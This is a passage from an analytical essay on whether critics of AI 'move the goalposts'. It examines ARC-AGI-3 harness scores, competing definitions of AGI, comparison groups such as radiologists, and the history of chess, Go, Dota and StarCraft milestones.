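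When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the requirement for including the game. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public for this testing without selecting them for any special skill. The baseline for each level is roughly the median of the players who completed it. Because this leaves out the people who got stuck, AI has to match a somewhat stronger group than ordinary people. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published by The Decoder, reported a higher baseline at launch, the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses the median instead. The foundation therefore made its standard easier when no model was close to meeting it, which is hard to explain as a way of protecting a conclusion.

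Astra's results in September depend on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores from the semi-private set of games that the foundation uses to test commercial models:

| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
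| Provider Adapter | Its own reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol got its score on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. In July, OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let Sol retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

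Which score to prefer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, because a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after each move. With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

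The foundation had defined beating the test beforehand as at least human-level action efficiency on games the system hadn't seen, averaged over all the private ones. With the adapter, Astra reached that level on the semi-private set, which is half of the private games. In September, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". This was consistent with Chollet's statement in the spring, reported by Semafor, that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

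### Whether any pass could count

A critic of this view can point out that ARC's designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so machines fail each new version at first. Once machines pass, the designers find that the test was narrower than it looked and start on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". If every pass shows only that the last test was weak, then no result could ever prove this view wrong.

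Chollet and his colleagues can reply that the comparison group limits how long they can keep raising the standard. They need tasks that ordinary people can do and machines can't, and those might run out. In a January 2025 foreword published by ARC Prize, Knoop and Chollet said that future versions of the test would focus on shrinking this gap "towards zero". They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. If nobody could find a skill that people pick up faster than the machine, the machine would meet the definition.

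ARC Prize has also made predictions that failed, and admitted it, so its view is not compatible with every result. Before launching the third version of its test, it expected AI to remain less efficient than people: a machine might solve a game but would need many more moves. ARC Prize now says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

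One failure can also count for more than many passes because a single skill that a system can't acquire disproves the claim that it can acquire *any* human skill, whereas no finite number of tests can prove that claim. This is a fair defence of looking for counterexamples, but scientists eventually accept general claims that have survived enough serious attempts to refute them. The foundation hasn't said how many versions a system would have to pass, or how long a search would have to go without finding a new gap, for the foundation to accept that the system was AGI.

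ARC may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that defining AGI by skill acquisition could tie the definition so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. A pass would then prove less than Astra's admirers think, but a failure would also be a poorer measure of how far a machine was from general intelligence. The best score on ARC's third version rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, even without the adapter, so the low scores at launch were a poor guide to how long the gap would last.

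The reply about ordinary people works only as long as ordinary people can pass the tests. *Continual-ARC* (2026) meets that condition. It objects that ARC measures learning only within a single episode, and proposes a long stream of puzzles to test whether a system builds up skill over time. People do that in any job, and Legg names it as something models still lack. But ARC Prize says it is also considering how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people never make a discovery, even though humanity as a whole does. If the next version requires discoveries, it will no longer compare machines with ordinary people, and its designers will need a new answer to the charge of moving the goalposts.

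## The view that there was no fixed standard to move

Some people think quarrels like the one between Legg and Marcus are partly empty. Each man had his own standard and seems to have kept to it, but the term "human-level" never had a fixed standard for either of them to move.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that many standards fit the definitions AI companies use. Matching humans could mean matching the best person at each task, a person picked at random, the average of all humanity, or many people working together. They conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

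Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar point mathematically. A claim that a system is generally capable must specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing and tools. The system's score is its average performance, weighted by how often each task comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.3 on everything else, while a typical person scores 0.6 on both. If 80% of the tasks are written, the model averages 0.78, which is higher than the person's score. If only 20% are written, it averages 0.42, which is lower. Two people with different mixes of tasks in mind could therefore disagree about whether the model was human-level without either of them changing a standard or getting a fact wrong.

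Whether an AI meets the human standard can also depend on the budget. When OpenAI's o3 passed the human baseline on the first version of ARC-AGI, its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person will solve one for about $5.

More testing wouldn't settle disputes of this kind. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values, so people who disagree about AGI may disagree about which abilities are worth having. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, gives an example. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model could do but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

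### Three radiologists out of four

CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, shows how much an AI's ranking against humans depends on the comparison group, even when the task is fixed. Its developers compared it with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them and worse than the other. But it was better at this task than over 99% of humanity, since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists and hardly anyone else can read a chest X-ray.

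Whether a radiology program is human-level, expert-level or superhuman depends on what those words mean. If it beat every radiologist except one brilliant diagnostician, some people would call it superhuman and others wouldn't. If the diagnostician then retired, those who had withheld the label would have to decide whether the program had become superhuman even though its performance hadn't changed.

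The claim that the program was better than most radiologists was also close to a guess, while the claim that it was better than most people was safe. If the four radiologists were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all radiologists the program would beat runs from about 19% to 99%. A larger trial would have given better evidence about the same comparison group, so asking for one wouldn't have been escalation.

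### Why the vagueness started to matter

People used these vague terms for decades without much trouble. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* explains this by comparing AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can easily agree to buy tickets to New York. As the trip gets closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then Brooklyn or Broadway, then which show and which seats. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes the same comparison with a drive to the Bay Area.

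Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives a reason why this happened to AGI in particular. If AI had improved evenly, perhaps from a schoolchild's level to a PhD graduate's, a system would have met all the usual definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose between them. But AI improved very unevenly, so there can be long gaps between meeting one definition and meeting the next. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks today's systems are inside it. By early 2026, serious people had announced at least three times that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

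In the first post on her Substack newsletter, she preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI" partly because it sounded vaguer, since experts used "AGI" in so many different ways. By 2026 she wanted people to name the specific development they meant, such as AI that does all AI research without human help, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

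*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* also draws the bolder conclusion that people argue about whether AGI has arrived because it is so close. One commenter mocked this reasoning by saying that heavy disagreement about what the Second Coming will look like must mean it is upon us. The criticism is fair, because people can disagree about a badly defined event however far off it is, and researchers had dozens of definitions of intelligence long before any machine came near meeting them. Vague definitions cause more problems when AGI is near, but disagreement about them is poor evidence that it is.

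### Choosing the comparison group by the decision

Fletcher and Khan ask what purpose a measure of human-level intelligence serves. Knowing the purpose may help settle which humans to use as the standard, because someone with a decision to make usually has a reason to prefer one comparison group.

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine should compare the machine with that worker, or with whoever else would take the job at that wage, across the whole job. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) imagines a language model that matches people at almost any single task, and can even string tasks together, but is still "as dumb as a brick" when put to work in an office. A licensing board needs to know whether a candidate is as safe as the weakest practitioner it would accept, who may be well below average. If the aim is new discoveries, the average scientist is a poor baseline,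 and perhaps any human is, because what matters is whether the machine has found something nobody knew.

To see how the same score can pass and fail, suppose a program reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients and finds 90 of the 100 who have pneumonia. Suppose also that every reader in the example raises the same number of false alarms.

- A rural clinic has no radiologist, and its nurses find 75 of the cases. With the program, the clinic would find 15 more, so the program passes.
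- A city hospital's radiologists find 95. If the hospital let the program replace them, it would miss five more people with pneumonia, so the program fails.
- A licensing board accepts any radiologist who finds at least 85. On this part of the job the program passes, although it is worse than the hospital's staff.
- A research group hopes to find signs of pneumonia that radiologists overlook. If radiologists wrote the answer key, the score can't help, because the program would lose marks for being right where they were wrong.

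Nobody in this example has moved the goalposts, because the hospital isn't evading the clinic's result by asking for 95 and the clinic isn't lowering a standard by accepting 90.

The same reasoning applies to definitions of AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that a definition meant to trigger safety precautions should apply early, even if that causes false alarms, while one meant to settle a contract has to lead to a result that both sides can accept. Forecasters may want a definition tied to a trend they can measure.

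Specifying a purpose doesn't prevent all evasion, since people can change the purpose after the result as easily as they can change the comparison group. If the clinic's manager asks whether the program would help her patients and a critic answers that it can't replace a radiologist, the critic may be right but has answered a different question. Appealing to a purpose also works much better when someone has a decision to make than when they are only curious. Many people who ask whether a machine is as intelligent as a person just want to know, and have no purpose that would determine the comparison group.

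### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because everybody could tell when a bomb had worked and using one changed the world at once. They think AGI will be neither obvious nor sudden, though many people expect it to be both. Their reasons are that no level of ability has special significance and that a capable system does little for the economy until firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work. With electricity and computing this took decades.

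They also explain why the definitions keep multiplying. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and those don't determine the effects, which also depend on how people use it. So nobody can tell on the day a system is released whether it will transform the economy, and people can only judge afterwards whether it was AGI in this sense.

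Their argument shows how a standard can move without anybody moving it. The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is an example. When machines take over a task, the task gets cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. That work then makes up more of the economy's value, so a system that could do most of the valuable work of 2025 might be unable to do most of the valuable work of 2035.

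Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. This was plainly too strong for Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2025, when valuable rights depended on such an announcement. In April 2026 they amended their agreement again, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. After that, less money depended on an announcement of AGI, but the companies gave no public reasons for the change, so it doesn't show that they had come to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

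The argument from slow adoption is also weaker against some of the milestones on Toner's list. If a system could do all AI research by itself, its developer could use it straight away, without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. That is a reason to watch for that ability, whether or not anybody calls it AGI.

### Scoring the definitions

One response to a vague standard is to replace a single threshold with several, as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed these levels in *Position* (2023) to provide a common language for comparing models. Aguilera Briones instead proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI, including theirs. In the spirit of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's explication, he asks what a definition needs to serve a particular purpose, in his case settling public claims that AGI has arrived.

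He gives each definition a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

1. Could competent people who disagree turn it into a test and accept the outcome?
2. Does it require breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
3. Does it make clear whether the system has to act on its own initiative?
4. Does it specify the comparison group, or some other standard, precisely enough to test?
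5. Does the rule keep its meaning over time, with any revisions on record and never applied to results already known?

He refuses to add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. His results for five kinds of definition follow.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison group | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
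| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a ladder of levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Full range of cognitive abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He rates none of the five as fully stable. Chollet's gets only a partial mark because scores on the first and second versions of ARC-AGI aren't comparable, even though the designers made the change openly and explained it.

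Aguilera Briones also audits who controls the definition. He records who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and can revise it internally, and the charter names nobody to certify that a system has met it. ARC has a public, non-profit programme, but the people who write its tasks also control their revision. He doesn't treat an interest in the verdict as proof that a definition is wrong.

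He tries the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could succeed under a definition based on task performance. *A Definition of AGI* also uses the well-educated adult, but it requires a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the models it tested had serious gaps, particularly in long-term memory. The same comparison group therefore led to opposite conclusions. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have made some of it outdated, but this difference between the definitions doesn't depend on how good the models are.

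The scheme comes from a single-author preprint, and nobody has validated it. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks himself, and he says it is an open question whether other people would give the same marks. The top row of the table deserves particular suspicion because he assembled its definition from things people commonly say, and no single person had proposed it. Some of its low marks may therefore reflect how he put it together. A defender of task performance could fix the tasks and the comparison group in advance and score much better.

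*The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* raises a practical difficulty with fixing the problem through better definitions. Most people won't hear about the new definition, so when the news reports that a system has met it, they will assume the system has achieved whatever they already understood by the word.

### A scale tied to everyone alive

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to replace "human-level" with a number. They take a test question and estimate *p*, the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. The difficulty of the question is then

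*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where the base *B* sets the size of a step. With *B* = 10, each step up means that a tenth as many people succeed. A question that everyone can answer has level 0, one that 10% can answer has level 1, one that 1% can answer has level 2, and so on. A question that half of humanity can answer has a level of about 0.3.

On this scale, raising the standard means moving to a higher number. Reading a chest X-ray would be at level 2 or above if only radiologists could do it. A problem that exactly one living person could solve would be at about 9.9. Someone who asked for level 0.3 last year and level 2 today can't easily claim that the standard is the same.

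*p* is hard to find because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues use text-only questions from five existing sources, including the PISA tests for 15-year-olds. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and ask it to estimate the rate for the whole world. In one PISA question, 19% of pupils correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model has to adjust that figure for people who left school long ago, never attended, or are too young or ill to try.

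To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of a subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at 0.92 or better. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the correlations were about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so on that measure the models made the estimates worse. For one group of countries, which included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the correlation was close to zero.

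Even the good result is weaker support than it looks. Each subgroup was part of the sample the models had to predict, which makes the task easier. About three-quarters of the people in the main ICAR study also lived in the United States. Extrapolating to the whole world is a much bigger step, and there are no true worldwide figures to check the estimates against.

The method was more useful for exposing a problem with existing scales. Researchers had already graded questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, roughly assuming that each level was ten times rarer than the one below. Romero and colleagues estimated the actual factor between levels, called the base, for each group of demands. It was about 32 for the volume of work a question involves, 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. With a base of 1.3, a question five levels harder is only about three or four times rarer, so "level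 5" in spatial reasoning and "level 5" in knowledge describe very different achievements. However, these estimates depend on the same language models, and some are based on few questions. For social reasoning, the estimates rated the supposedly harder questions as easier.

The scale also requires a choice of comparison group. Romero and colleagues admit that a world population that includes babies and people with cognitive decline makes human level easier for AI to reach than a sample of healthy, educated adults would. They answer that the population only fixes the units, much as the freezing point of water does for temperature, and that any group of people can then be placed on the scale. This seems right, but the clinic and the hospital would still have to decide what level on the scale they need.

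### Vague words with clear cases

The obvious objection to this view is that a vague word can still apply clearly to some things. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Toner grants that love, life and justice are also fuzzy but useful concepts. *AGI is Here* accepts that even a crisp definition becomes vague in a complicated world, but maintains that some definitions of AGI are wrong. The term exists to contrast with narrow AI, which can do some things as well as a human but not others, so a definition that could be met by a system that only reads postcodes fails to draw that contrast.

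Majumdar's claim that statements about AGI are "not false but undefined" unless they specify a set of tasks and the other details his framework requires is too broad, even within that framework. If a system does better than people on every task within the same budget, its average is higher whatever mix of tasks anyone chooses, and if it does worse on every task, its average is always lower. The mix determines the result only when the system is better at some tasks and worse at others. Current AI is in that position, so the view fits the present argument about AGI well, but it doesn't follow that every claim about human-level performance has the same problem.

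Many people also made quite definite claims. A critic who says that no program will pass a particular exam at the official pass mark has set a standard, however vague "human-level" may be. If a program passes and the critic then asks for the top mark, the critic has moved that standard. Chess is an even clearer case. A program that beats the world champion in a match under tournament rules has exceeded the standard of the average player, the expert and the champion, so nobody needs to settle which of them "human-level" meant.

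## Games: from club players to world champions

AI researchers named the chess champion as their target when their programs could barely play, rather than after the programs had beaten weaker players. We can check this because chess has a recognised champion and a long written record.

### The champion as the first target

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk he had written with Allen Newell. The first, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". According to the talk, one program of the day played a fair game of checkers, and several others could handle "the rudiments of chess".

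Some people thought this wasn't ambitious enough. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) mentions a Russian cyberneticist who called the ten-year estimate conservative. It also quotes Fred Gruenberger of the RAND Corporation, who suggested in 1962 that researchers aim for a program that "plays better than any man could". So the standard of playing better than the best human was also proposed before any program could challenge a decent amateur.

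The date was off by thirty years, since no program won a match against a reigning champion until 1997. Simon still defended the predictions in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That was generous, but he was excusing the missed deadline and didn't suggest that beating a weaker player would have been enough.

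### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the forecast with actual progress two years before its deadline. A program at Los Alamos had played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then wrote that "we can beat a beginner", but their own program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus concluded that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess".

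He mentioned children and amateurs to show how far the programs were from the champion. A critic who does this hasn't promised to be impressed when a program beats an amateur, just as someone who says a runner can't finish a mile hasn't promised to call him an Olympian once he can.

In 1967, however, Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he described himself as a rank amateur. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves, with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, which began with "Still" and added that the championship was only two years away.

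Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that the remark was part of a larger argument. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game. He pointed out that Dreyfus had also put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and had said that the boundary of what they could do was near. Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development, and argued that either answer would hurt Dreyfus:

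- If he said no, because the program played only creditable tournament chess and hadn't won the world championship, he would be saying merely that machines weren't superhuman. That was no reason to accuse researchers of self-delusion, since many of them hoped only for ordinary human competence.
- If he said yes, he would have to explain why anyone should trust the method that had misled him about chess when he applied it to translation or vision.

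This is an early and unusually exact version of the complaint about moving goalposts. Papert thought that Dreyfus meant superhuman intelligence when arguing that machines couldn't have it, and ordinary intelligence when criticising the people trying to build it. But Papert wrote both answers himself, and doesn't show that Dreyfus ever gave the first. The second answer is more damaging, because within two years the boundary that Dreyfus had thought was near turned out to be beyond the level of at least one amateur.

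A single game against a weak player couldn't settle much. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was uninterested in hearing again about the ten-year-old's win, and found Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus not much more interesting.

### Levy's bet

The next dispute had much clearer terms. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), McCarthy then said that he wasn't strong enough to beat Levy, but that a program would be within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

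This is a simple form of pre-commitment. The two sides named the human, the deadline and the stake before anyone knew the result, so neither could later claim to have meant an average player or a grandmaster.

Levy waited until the programs were worth playing. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977. He won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3½–1½, though some accounts give him another point.

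He had won the bet but lost a game, and he admitted that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. Five years before the match, he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but now he said almost nothing would surprise him. He and the magazine *Omni* then offered $5,000 to the first program that beat him. The new challenge was no harder than the old one, since he was still the opponent. In 1989, a program called Deep Thought beat him 4–0 to win the prize, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

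Levy's later forecasts were less successful. In 1996 *Popular Science* asked him about Garry Kasparov's upcoming match with IBM's Deep Blue, and he said he would stake his life on Kasparov being able to win 6–0. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2.

### A published ladder

The strongest evidence against goalpost-moving in chess is a prize that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established in 1980. He offered $100,000 for the first program to defeat a reigning world champion and smaller awards for reaching lower levels, none of which had yet been won. The smallest went to the builders of Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories that reached the level of a chess master. Anyone who objected in the 1980s that a program hadn't beaten the champion was applying a standard that the field had already published.

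Deep Thought won the intermediate prize of $10,000. Chess Programming Wiki describes this as an award for reaching international master level, while Time called it an award for a grandmaster rating, which is higher. The rule specified that a program had to perform above 2500 on the United States Chess Federation's rating scale over 25 consecutive games, so people who disagreed about what to call that level could still agree that Deep Thought had reached it.

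Although the target was agreed, a panel of experts at a 1984 conference couldn't agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. By 1989 two programs had beaten grandmasters, and the goal looked reachable. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, predicted that he would hold out for perhaps a few more years and called victory over the humans a "long sought-after goal" of AI.

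Deep Blue won its rematch against Kasparov in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were drawn, and Deep Blue won the last (The Institute, 2021). *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reports that the deciding game lasted barely more than an hour. Deep Blue's builders collected the $100,000 Fredkin Prize that summer. The worldwide debate about man and machine surprised the builders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

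Deep Blue's one-point win over Garry Kasparov in their six-game match in 1997 was weak evidence of who was the stronger player. Kasparov wanted another match, but IBM declined, and some people thought the conditions had favoured the computer. Asking for more games didn't raise the standard, because the human in the comparison was still the world champion. Later matches supplied the missing evidence. Several matches in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, but in 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, who was then champion. Hardly anybody has since disputed that computers are stronger.

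### What a champion was supposed to prove

People did change their minds about whether a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to do it. He thought that programs might one day beat everyone, but that they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. He imagined that one of them, asked for a game, might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

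According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Kasparov made a similar argument in 1989. He thought a computer could not beat the world champion because a computer able to do so would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays.

Both men accepted the champion as the comparison group. They also inferred that playing chess so well would take general intelligence, which Deep Blue disproved. The computer scientist Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, observes that Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry or even answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

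At a meeting at Google in 2014, Hofstadter admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He also stopped treating the game as informative. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that we learn nothing from its play about how people play, or how Kasparov sees a board.

It is hard to call this an evasion, though it looks like the AI effect. Hofstadter had said in advance that a program good enough to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and he had described what that would look like. Deep Blue could then beat nearly anyone and was obviously not generally intelligent. He could either say that it was or give up the link between chess skill and general intelligence, and only the second fitted the facts. He also didn't ask for a stronger opponent, which would have been pointless by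 then.

Davis's own defence of Hofstadter is more questionable. After Kasparov won the 1996 match, Davis argued that in a deeper sense it proved Hofstadter "profoundly right". Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it, which Davis took to be the power of abstraction that Hofstadter's book was about. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if the next program defeated this ability within a chess match, as it did a year later. But if Kasparov's win was evidence for the power of abstraction, his loss should have been some evidence against it, at least in chess. Davis may well be right that a reasoner who can abstract is far more creative and adaptable than one who can't, but in that case neither match tested that claim much.

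Researchers drew a similar lesson about what to work on. In *Game Playing*, Epstein accepts that programs play many board games as well as the most expert humans, or better. She doesn't withdraw that concession, but she proposes new challenges concerning how programs play, based on human players' abilities to learn, plan, allocate resources and combine several kinds of knowledge.

### How far apart the levels are

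Chess also shows how much room there is between a competent human and the best one, because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the winner of a game gains points and the loser drops some, and upsets move the ratings more than expected results do. A win scores 1 and a draw ½. If a player's opponent is rated *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

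*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

For equal players *d* is 0 and *E* is ½. For a player 400 points behind, *E* is 1/11, or about 9%.

A club player rated 1500 is 1,337 points below a champion rated 2837, which is about the rating of the world's best player in recent years. Dividing that gap by 400 and raising 10 to the result gives about 2,200, so the club player can expect roughly one point from every 2,200 games against the champion. A modern chess engine rated 3700 is 863 points above the champion. The same calculation gives about 144, so the champion can expect about one point from every 145 games against the engine, perhaps as two draws.

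| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club player (1500) | David Levy at his peak (2360) | 860 | 0.70% |
| Club player (1500) | Champion (2837) | 1,337 | 0.05% |
| Champion (2837) | Engine (3700) | 863 | 0.69% |
| Club player (1500) | Engine (3700) | 2,200 | 0.0003% |

The champion's chances against the engine are therefore about the same as a club player's against Levy in 1971. The gap between the club player and the champion is larger than the gap between the champion and the engine, so most of the climb from club player to engine was within the range of human skill. A program rated 2000 would score about 95% against the club player and less than 1% against the champion. Two people could look at these results and disagree about whether the program was human-level or hopeless.

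These figures are rougher than they appear. Nobody plays 2,200 games against the champion, so the formula extrapolates far beyond the results used to set the ratings. Engines also earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so an engine's 3700 may not mean the same as a 3700 earned against people. The order of the players isn't in doubt, though. By one estimate, Deep Blue played at a level of about 2850 in 1997, which would make it only a slight favourite against the best human today.

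### Go: Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

After 1997, many researchers turned their attention to Go. The subtitle of Peterson's article lists the games that computers had conquered and includes the question "What's next?" Dreyfus had put Go beside chess in 1965, as another game with too many possibilities for a computer to work through. Go was therefore already a hurdle before Deep Blue won, though switching to a new game can look like refusing to accept the last result.

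DeepMind's program AlphaGo played three human opponents, each stronger than the last. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, together with a match that March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the most successful Go players in history. DeepMind had therefore named a harder opponent itself before outsiders had time to dismiss the win over Fan.

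People had good reason to think that Fan's defeat proved little about Lee, because Fan held the second of the nine professional ranks and Lee held the highest. After studying AlphaGo's games against Fan, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, but he lost 4–1. During the match he said that the defeat was his own and not humanity's, which was gracious but left open whether another player might have done better.

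Around the time of Lee's match, Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, wrote that AlphaGo might beat Lee but couldn't beat him. The Institute calls Lee "the world champion", but Go has several international titles and no single world champion as chess does, so one could reasonably think that the best human hadn't played yet. In May 2017 Ke lost 3–0 to a stronger version of the program. He said that AlphaGo had still seemed quite human the year before, but now played like a god of Go.

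Ke's objection was escalation in the strict sense, but it was also a prediction that could fail, and when it failed he accepted the result. The record would look much worse if he had declined to play or had later found a reason to discount the match.

Once no stronger human was available, the comparisons changed again. AlphaGo had learned partly from human guidance. *First AlphaGo; Now AlphaZero* (Laursen, 2018) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind measured it against the best-known chess and shogi programs. DeepMind also emphasised that one system had mastered more than one game, which is evidence of breadth that beating a champion at a single game cannot provide.

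### Dota and StarCraft: almost the same game

Chess and Go programs played by the same rules as their opponents. In video games, developers often changed the rules to make the problem manageable, which made "better than the best humans" harder to interpret.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five control characters called heroes. It lost to professional teams in August 2018, but in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won over 99% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. This looks conclusive by the standard that settled chess, which was a win over the champion.

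But both sides could choose from only 17 heroes, out of more than a hundred in the full game. A large part of professional Dota is choosing heroes that work well together and against the other team's, and OG had spent years learning combinations that the rules excluded. People who object that this wasn't full Dota are still asking for a win against OG, but at the game in which OG had become champions. They could also see the restriction before the match began.

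DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and command armies in real time. In matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5–0 each. The Institute lists AlphaStar as the first AI program to defeat StarCraft II professionals. Critics replied that it could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera, and that it could issue commands in bursts of inhuman speed and accuracy. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, then won an exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera.

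This criticism came after the result, which makes it more suspicious than the complaint about heroes, but it was still fair. People wanted to know whether the program had better strategy, and very fast clicking can win battles without better strategy. DeepMind largely accepted the point. Its next version, in October 2019, worked through a camera view, had limits on how fast it could act, and played all three factions instead of one.

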